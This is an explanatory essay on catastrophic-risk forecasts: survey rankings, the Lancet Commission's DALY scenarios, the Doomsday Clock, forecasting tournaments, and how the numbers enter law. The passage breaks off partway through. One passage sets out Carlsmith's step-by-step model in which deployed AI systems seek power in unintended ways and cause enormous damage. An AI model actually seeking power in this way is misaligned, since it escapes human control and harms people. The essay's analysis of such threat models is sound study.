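# Catastrophic-risk forecasts as instruments of governance, and their effect on the openness of the future

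## What is a catastrophic-risk forecast, and who issues them?

A catastrophic-risk forecast is a published statement of how likely a worldwide disaster is or how severe it would be. United Nations bodies, national governments, business forums, medical journals and private foundations all issue such forecasts, on subjects including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and the misuse of artificial intelligence. Officials also use them in risk-based governance, which means setting public duties, priorities and limits according to assessed risk. Assessments of dangers on this scale extend decades ahead and concern people who have no vote on them.

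This literature uses two overlapping terms. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. There is no fixed threshold, but in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that ten million deaths would qualify and ten thousand would not, leaving the range in between vague. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if it killed comparatively few people.

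Catastrophic-risk forecasts come in four forms. A probability is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, usually by a given date. A ranking puts dangers in order. A scenario describes a possible course of events and its consequences, often alongside a second course for comparison. A threshold is the level of a measurable quantity beyond which the danger becomes unacceptable. These are different kinds of claim, and much confusion in public debate comes from reading one as another.

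### Probabilities and thresholds

A probability gives the least detail of the four. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament for specialists and practised forecasters. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 percent, and the forecasters' was 1 percent. If such figures are trustworthy, a funder or a ministry can use them to compare the risks from an asteroid and a virus on one scale.

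Thresholds are more familiar from environmental policy. The Earth Commission, an international team of natural and social scientists, set out several in *A just world on a safe planet*, its recent joint report with the journal *The Lancet Planetary Health*. The report quantifies "safe and just" boundaries for the Earth system and estimates the minimum access to natural resources that people need for a dignified life. It calls the space between the boundaries and this minimum a corridor, and translates it into terms that cities and companies can use. Rockström and colleagues, writing for the same commission in *Nature* in 2023, put the safe limit for global warming at 1.5°C and the just limit, meant to spare people from significant harm, at 1°C. Climate science can estimate what happens at each temperature, but which limit a government ought to adopt depends on how much harm it will accept,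 and to whom.

### What a ranking records

Risk rankings attract press coverage. One example is the United Nations' second Global Risk Report, released on 15 September 2026. The UN says it surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries, drawn from governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), respondents assessed each of 28 risks for its likelihood, its severity, how soon it might arrive, how ready multilateral institutions are to handle it, and what helps or blocks a response. The report mainly ranks risks by "importance", which the first edition of the *UN Global Risk Report* defined as a combination of perceived likelihood and perceived severity.

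Failure to act on climate change ranked first. Large-scale war ranked fourth in importance and fifth in imminence, where it had risen sixteen places since 2024, according to *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. Thirty-six percent of respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of such a war within a year, and 76 percent within seven years. The 36 percent figure is the share of respondents who held that expectation, not the probability of war, and it doesn't measure how confident they were.

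The UN acknowledges that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk", a warning quoted in *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). For example, pandemics and other biological threats each fell eight places in importance, to 20th and 19th. The UN attributes this to a shift of attention six years after Covid-19, and nothing in the survey suggests that a new pandemic has become less likely. According to *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica, 2026), the UN report also warns that environmental risks lower down the list have become less visible but no less dangerous, and that issues that get less attention often lose funding too. If so, publishing the rankings may help direct money to the risks that already get the most attention. Despite the article's title, respondents ranked climate inaction first.

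The other prominent ranking appears in the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published in January by the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual Davos meeting. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the Forum surveyed its network of academics, executives, officials and civil-society leaders about 33 risks, and more than 1,300 of them responded. The report's stated purpose is to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities (World Economic Forum, 2026), so the questions cover three horizons: 2026, 2028 and 2036.

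For 2026 itself, respondents most often picked "geoeconomic confrontation" (18 percent), meaning states' use of sanctions, tariffs, investment controls and similar measures as weapons against each other. Another 14 percent picked "state-based armed conflict", which includes civil wars as well as wars between states. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) puts extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems in the first three places in the ten-year ranking, even though most environmental risks had fallen in the two-year one.

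The UN and the Forum surveyed samples of almost the same size but ranked different dangers first, and the Forum's top danger depends on the year in question. Both surveys are informative because they record the worries of experienced people, and a shift of sixteen places in two years probably means something. But neither sample is a random draw from humanity or even from experts, and the organisers chose the lists. Many of the listed dangers also would not count as catastrophic under the definitions above. A trade war, for example, can ruin economies without threatening worldwide death. The rankings are good at showing which dangers influential people are prepared to act on. The UN's respondents thought international institutions were better at issuing warnings than at reducing risks, and 86 percent of them called funding for prevention inadequate.

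### The Lancet Commission's two futures

Scenarios take more work to produce. In December 2022 the British medical journal *The Lancet* announced a commission on threats to health over the rest of the century, and it published the results in October 2026. Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, chaired the group of 35. The commission measured lost health in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), a standard unit in public health. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

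For each threat, the commission modelled plausible best and worst courses from 2025 to 2100, added up the healthy years lost under each, and took the difference. The World Health Summit, in *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, calls the result "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, where "amenable" means that policy could in principle prevent the loss. HealthStat.gr reported in *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026) that a threat had to meet three conditions to be listed as catastrophic: a potential loss of at least a billion DALYs by 2100, enough data to model it, and real room for policy to change the outcome.

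Seventeen threats passed the commission's screening, most of them slow and familiar, such as smoking, high blood pressure, air pollution and poor schooling. The commission judged two capable of causing extinction, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of artificial intelligence, and rated both unlikely. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) reports some of the estimates. Holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years of life. Preventing nuclear conflict would save 9.35 billion, along with 133 million lives, and reducing the risk from malicious AI would save 10.4 billion.

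In the definition, an "expected" loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 2 percent chance of four billion deaths counts the same as the certainty of 80 million. The nuclear figure is therefore an average over many possible centuries, most of them without such a war, rather than the toll of any actual war. Averaging lets the commission compare nuclear war with blood pressure, but the result is only as good as the probability used. The probability for AI is shaky and hard to reconcile with the requirement of enough data. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports "wide divergence" among the forecasters the commission consulted, and describes the AI estimate as theoretical because no malicious AI event on a global scale has yet occurred.

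The press accounts also disagree, so comparisons between threats need care. CNN puts the loss from malicious AI at about the same level as the loss from obesity. *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it, puts the loss from obesity at 23.1 billion healthy years, more than double the AI figure. The blog is a weak source, but it gives uncertainty ranges.

By stopping the count in 2100, the commission leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, the people whose absence, in the philosophical literature, sets extinction apart from other disasters. The commission places its two extinction threats in a separate tier at the top of a "pyramid", but its calculations treat them only as large losses, smaller than the loss from obesity if the Italian figures hold.

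According to an editorial in *The Lancet*, the purpose is to prompt action and "not to rank threats", though ranking is hard to avoid once seventeen dangers have been converted into one unit. It might be fairer to say that the commission produced something close to a conditional forecast, which gives the risk separately for each course of action. It falls short of one because the gap between the best and worst cases includes luck as well as policy, and does not show what any particular law or budget would achieve. The climate comparison, which states two temperatures, comes nearest. *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, in Business Today, points out that the commission does not predict either extinction event. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) covered the Berlin launch under a headline that gave the commission's answer as "maybe".

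The report is intended for leaders in finance, defence, climate and security as well as health, according to HealthStat.gr. In *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the Washington think tank CSIS had earlier said it expected Murray to present the report at the Munich Security Conference, where defence ministers meet.

### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known forecast, the Doomsday Clock, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four forms. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it at 85 seconds to midnight, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. This was four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever (University of Chicago, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,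 *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). Its reasons this year included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation.

A committee sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement, without a formula for converting treaties or temperatures into seconds. At the end of the Cold War the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, the Associated Press reported in *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). The present setting of 85 seconds is a twelfth of that, but nobody takes this to mean that catastrophe is twelve times as likely. A reader can learn only how the board ranks the years, and it thinks 2026 is worse than 2025 and far worse than 1991. That is little information for a forecast, but the Clock has lasted almost eighty years as a public signal, partly because its hands can also move back.

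### How the practice grew

The Clock dates from 1947, two years after scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin. It belongs to a first generation of warnings in which physicists spoke on their own authority about a weapon they understood better than the public did. The 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which raised the possibility that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, is of the same kind. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) relied on a computer model instead. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an association of industrialists and scientists. The model linked population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and the team ran it forward under different assumptions. In the standard run, growth overshot its limits and collapsed before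 2100, while in other runs early restraint led to a stable world. The team denied that it was making predictions, but much of its audience read the book as one.

Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" gave the field its central concept. It defined these risks by their effect on humanity's whole future, and included a lasting global tyranny as well as extinction. The World Economic Forum began its annual risk reports in 2006, and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, started its own series about a decade later. The dangers covered have kept changing. The Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* had chapters on pandemics and supervolcanoes, while the 2026 edition concentrates on five risks, which Future Earth lists in *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* as climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military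 decision-making and asteroids. States and international bodies were the last to issue such reports. Congress passed a law in 2022 that led to an assessment by the RAND Corporation for the US government, and the UN's reports grew out of *Our Common Agenda*, the programme that Secretary-General António Guterres published in 2021.

### The dispute

Defenders of these forecasts say that they protect the future, because people cannot guard against a danger that nobody has described, and an early warning leaves more room to respond than an emergency does. Murray, presenting the Lancet findings, stressed that humanity "still has the agency to act". Critics, many of them political theorists and sociologists of risk, answer that forecasts narrow the future. They argue that an official body that names the catastrophe to avoid also partly decides which policies count as responsible and which hopes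 as reckless.

The first UN report offered policymakers a choice between breakdown, the status quo and a breakthrough to a "more prosperous, greener and safer world". Defenders of such forecasts will see this as an invitation to choose, while critics will point out that two of the three options are there to be rejected and that the report has already defined the third.

The two camps may also mean different things by "the future". Defenders usually mean that people will be alive and have prospects. Critics mean the range of lives and institutions that those people could still choose, or even imagine. A government measure that protects people's survival might also narrow their choices, and a society that kept every option open could still be destroyed by one of them.

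## How are the probabilities produced, and can they be checked?

The probabilities that defenders and critics of catastrophic-risk forecasts argue about are produced in very different ways. Astronomers can count craters to estimate the risk from asteroids, but human extinction caused by artificial intelligence has left nothing to count, so researchers ask people for their judgement. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, lists horizon-scanning, expert elicitation and scenario-building among the field's common methods. All three depend more on judgement than on measurement.

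### Counting past events

Natural dangers have the best-supported probabilities, because past events leave traces. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, about the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. Telescope surveys refine this estimate, since astronomers have tracked almost all the near-Earth asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit in the next hundred years.

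Anyone who estimates a probability from past frequencies assumes that the record is nearly complete and that the future will resemble it. The record of supervolcanic eruptions is patchy. Geologists used to estimate that the largest eruptions, which eject at least a thousand billion tonnes of material, happened every 45,000 to 714,000 years on average. In *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018), Jonathan Rougier and colleagues allowed for missing eruptions and estimated an average gap of 17,000 years, with a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000. The chance of such an eruption in the next century is about 0.6 percent using their central estimate and 0.01 percent using the longest gap in the older range.

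Even a good estimate of this kind gives only the chance of an eruption, not of a worldwide catastrophe. Humans survived the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. The death toll from a similar eruption would depend on harvests, food stocks and trade.

How long humanity has survived can be used to estimate an upper limit on the combined extinction risk from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that a species facing a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000 per year. They note that this argument does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Sundaram and Mani report a similar divide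 in the wider literature, where researchers consider volcanoes, asteroids and space weather unlikely to end humanity but are much less sure about human-made threats.

### Multiplying the steps

When there is no record of a disaster, an analyst can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. A common chain for nuclear war runs from the conflict to burning cities, then to soot in the upper atmosphere, and then to famine. Climate scientists can test parts of this chain with the models they use for volcanic ash, but nobody can test the probability given to the first step, that leaders start the war.

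For AI, the best-known model of this type is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a forecasting tournament with its organisers, sets out four of his steps, all by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to matter (65 percent).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 percent).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
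- Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (65 percent).

The product of these probabilities is about 14 percent. Carlsmith then allowed for the chance that humanity regains control and estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent.

Critics of such a model can say which step is wrong, but small disagreements about the steps compound. If all four figures were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 25 percent, and if all four were ten points lower, it would be 6 percent. Few people could confidently claim to know any of the four to within ten points. The model also covers only one route to disaster, so its estimate will be too low if there are others.

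### Asking experts

Structured expert elicitation is meant to produce better judgements than a simple vote would. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers with reasons, and answer again. The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test in which experts also answer questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. Doing well on these questions gives their judgements more weight.

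Both methods assume that the panel contains people who know something about the question. Cooke's also assumes that people who do well on questions with known answers will do well on the question whose answer is unknown. That is reasonable for estimating how often a valve fails, but less obviously reasonable for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. The choice of panel matters too. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8 percent of the recent academic literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, and authors in Africa for 1.1 percent.

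In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three skilled generalist forecasters to find better questions about the danger from AI. They asked which near-term events would most change the interviewees' views of that danger. This produced 75 questions whose answers people will be able to look up. An expert who names such an event in advance has at least said what would count against her opinion.

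### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was much larger and was partly a response to Covid-19. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls that some people claimed after the pandemic to have seen it coming. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large group had expected.

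The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people whom Tetlock's earlier research had identified as unusually accurate on political and economic questions a year or two ahead. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. Everyone forecast the main existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some shorter-run questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

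Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, had to write down their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others.

A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, relies on the hope that people who understand others' reasoning also make better judgments about the world. Some evidence supports this over short periods, but none does over a century.

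The median forecasts for 2100 come from Hadshar, the interview, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, including its readers' discussion. The expert forecasts for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each danger, while the two totals come from experts in every field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
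| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts and superforecasters almost agreed about natural extinction, where there is a record of past events. Karger takes this as a sign that experts do not exaggerate every danger. The experts' figures for extinction from AI and nuclear weapons were seven or eight times the superforecasters'. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

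Four months of debate did little to change the forecasts. The AI experts' median for extinction fell from 6 percent to 3 percent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and Karger warns against reading much into even these changes. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that people who weigh evidence impartially should have moved closer together. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong.

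A follow-up brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other well. Yet the answer to the best short-run question they could find would probably narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

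The samples have problems. Readers of the full report noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement has long promoted concern about existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger puts the number of nuclear specialists at around ten. The participants were willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and may not think like their colleagues.

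A survey of the general public raised a more basic doubt. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. The researchers then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell 600,000-fold, to one in 30 million, although respondents had been given no new information about AI. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it. Respondents may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but nobody had tried the experiment on them at the time of Karger's interview.

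### Checking the short-run forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably.

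Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected clean hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and at least thirty times as much carbon to be captured from the air as actually was.

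The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. These results give no reason to treat the AI experts as better guides to AI catastrophe, and weighting forecasters by their record so far would not favour either the more worried or the less worried.

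Participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' answers, gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the median probability of extinction was 3 percent overall and 0.24 percent for the top fifth, but that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Their advantage may therefore reflect familiarity with one another's opinions rather than skill at predicting the future.

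### Toby Ord's one in six

The most quoted estimate comes from one person, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He considered AI the largest single risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, and the risk from all natural dangers together at one in ten thousand.

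Ord said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. A reader who accepts them must assume that one well-read person can compare risks across astronomy, virology and computer science. Karger admires Ord's book but remarks that many people cite its forecasts even though Ord is not a specialist in most of the fields it covers. During the tournament, when one participant cited a philosopher's estimate, another would reply that it was only an opinion.

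Ord's estimates are hard to compare with the superforecasters' because he also counts disasters that humanity survives but cannot recover from. Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it five times as likely to cause extinction. They also thought nuclear war more likely than an engineered pathogen to end humanity, which is the reverse of Ord's order. These figures don't really support Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratios between the risks and disagree only about their size.

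Ord's estimate of one in six also reflects his expectation that humanity will start to take the dangers seriously. He said the figure would otherwise be about one in three.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that catastrophic-risk probabilities cannot be checked, at least for AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as an insurer does, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for a particular asteroid. AI extinction has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

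Even one of the world's best records on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster estimates remote dangers accurately, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1 percent, she overstates the risk ten-thousandfold, but her penalty will almost always be only 0.0001, too small to noticeably affect her overall score.

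Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that before a liberal state restricts what people do, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. Their main example is limits on the open release of AI models. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or small.

Karger responds to such doubts by arguing that officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on the dangers of AI are assuming that the risk is big enough to be worth the time. Once people write their numbers down, others can see where they disagree. The blogger Scott Alexander made a related point a few months before the essay, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frankfurtian Probabilities*. He argued that a probability does not have to show how much evidence supports it, and that people who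 refuse to give one usually use vaguer words that express the same judgement. Inaction also needs a justification, because a government that ignores a danger when the estimates are poor is acting as if the danger were small, and it has no better evidence for that.

These replies are good, but they do not justify every use of the numbers. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, despite disagreeing about the risk, so the exact probability may hardly matter to a foundation choosing research projects. It would matter under a law that required action once the risk of extinction passed 1 percent, because the AI experts' median is above that threshold, the superforecasters' is below it, and there is currently no test of which group is right.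 Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong in that case, but weaker for asteroids, where the probabilities have the kind of support they ask for.

### What quiet years can prove

Sceptics sometimes point to the disasters that have not happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that sixty years without runaway self-improvement by machines should make people doubt that an AI catastrophe is near. This reasoning is sound in principle, but it is usually much weaker than it feels.

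Take two views of some danger, one that the risk is 1 percent a year and the other that it is 0.1 percent. The difference matters a great deal, since over a century the first comes to 63 percent and the second to about 10 percent. The chance of getting through a single year safely is 0.99 on the first view and 0.999 on the second. After *n* quiet years the evidence therefore favours the lower risk by

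(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1.

A year in which no state uses a nuclear weapon in war is very weak evidence for a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent, favouring the lower figure by only 1.009 to 1. No state has used one in war in the 81 years since 1945, and if the yearly risk had been constant, that record would favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. The ratio reaches 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, after about 331 years without use. Distinguishing a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent to the same standard would take over 3,300 years.

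The calculation also assumes that the danger was present for all of El Louadi's sixty years. For most of that time, no one had built a machine that could conceivably have caused the catastrophe, so those years provide almost no evidence about the machines that came later.

A single disaster would be far more informative, favouring the 1 percent view over the 0.1 percent view by 10 to 1. Survivors of a war or a pandemic could revise their estimates accordingly, but extinction would leave nobody to observe that a low forecast had failed.

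In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that observers always find a past in which their own species survived, and so tend to underestimate dangers that would have left no observers. On the most extreme version of this view, humanity's survival so far is no evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors considered the problem and concluded that it was unlikely to invalidate their upper limit on natural risk. Their figures also fit the extinction rates of other mammals, which avoid this problem because humans can observe those extinctions.

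### Forecasts that change what they describe

A self-altering forecast is one whose publication changes the chance of the event it describes. This can happen when the event depends on governments or voters, because they can read the forecast and respond to it. Asteroid forecasters have an advantage because an asteroid doesn't react to forecasts.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described how a forecast can cause or prevent what it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he told of a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear it is about to collapse and withdraw their money. In 1936 he had discussed forecasts that defeat themselves, such as Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. That prediction helped inspire the labour movement, which slowed the process. Most warnings of catastrophe are likewise meant to prevent what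 they predict.

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about forecasts of economic variables such as prices. Both papers found that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. A correct public forecast exists as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

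If a government acts only when a forecast reaches some threshold, there may be no single number that a forecaster can publish that will be true. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 10 percent if the government does nothing and 1 percent if it acts, and suppose it acts only if the published figure is at least 5 percent. If the forecaster publishes 5 percent or more, the government acts and the risk is 1 percent, so her figure is too high. If she publishes less than 5 percent, the government does nothing and the risk is 10 percent, so her figure is too low.

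Now suppose the government responds by degrees, so that the risk is 10 percent minus 0.8 times the published figure. The forecaster needs a number *p* that is still right after everyone has reacted to it:

*p* = 10 − 0.8*p*, so 1.8*p* = 10, and *p* ≈ 5.6 percent.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster publishes a risk of 5.6 percent, the government responds, and the actual risk becomes 5.6 percent. If she published 10 percent instead, the government would do more and the risk would fall to 2 percent, so the world would be safer even though her forecast was false. A forecaster who cares about the outcome therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and officials who know this have a reason to discount what she tells them.

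A conditional forecast avoids the trap. The forecaster in the first example can publish two figures, 10 percent without action and 1 percent with it. Both remain true whatever the government decides, provided that publication has no other effect on the risk. She doesn't have to guess what politicians will do, and she gains nothing by distorting the figures to influence them. It remains a political question whether reducing the risk by nine percentage points is worth the money, the restrictions and the side effects.

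Few existing estimates take this form. Ord comes fairly close, putting the risk at one in three without a serious response and one in six with the response he expects, but he does not tie either figure to a particular measure. After the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 0.225 to 1 percent on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2070. That estimate is conditional on a technology, so a minister cannot use it to predict what a given law would do.

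### Y2K and the swine flu that never came

Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because once a government has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. After each of two well-known warnings, the authorities acted, the disaster did not happen, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

The first was the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent at least $300 billion worldwide on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong that night.

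The Y2K fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Repairs clearly prevented other failures, but it is harder to say whether they prevented a catastrophe. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed to countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare and had few problems, and concluded that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders reply that those places relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. The warning was probably right about the fault but exaggerated the consequences of leaving some of it unrepaired.

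The 1976 swine flu programme is much less disputed. Early that year a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Some specialists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The government began vaccinating in October and had reached about 45 million people by mid-December, when it stopped because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

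The pandemic never came, but not because of the vaccine. The virus had already failed to spread beyond Fort Dix months before the first injection, and other countries that did not vaccinate their whole populations had no pandemic either. The original warning may still have been reasonable, because a danger with a 5 percent chance usually does not occur, and officials in March could not have known how the virus would behave.

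Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), mainly criticised how officials had made their decisions. The officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to the whole country as a single decision, and had planned no point at which to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine in the summer, stored it, and waited to see whether anyone outside Fort Dix caught the disease.

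## How do forecasts enter policy, and do governments act on them?

A catastrophic-risk forecast is binding only when a law or agreed procedure ties it to something a particular person or body must do. Governments have done this by ordering officials to assess the risks, scoring them in a planning register, setting a risk level that triggers a response, turning a scientific finding into a target date, and writing a definition of catastrophe into companies' duties. Some of these arrangements have changed what governments do. Others support the view of the UN's survey respondents that institutions are better at warning of risks than at reducing them.

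### A duty to assess: the American law of 2022

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk, in coordination with the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years after that.

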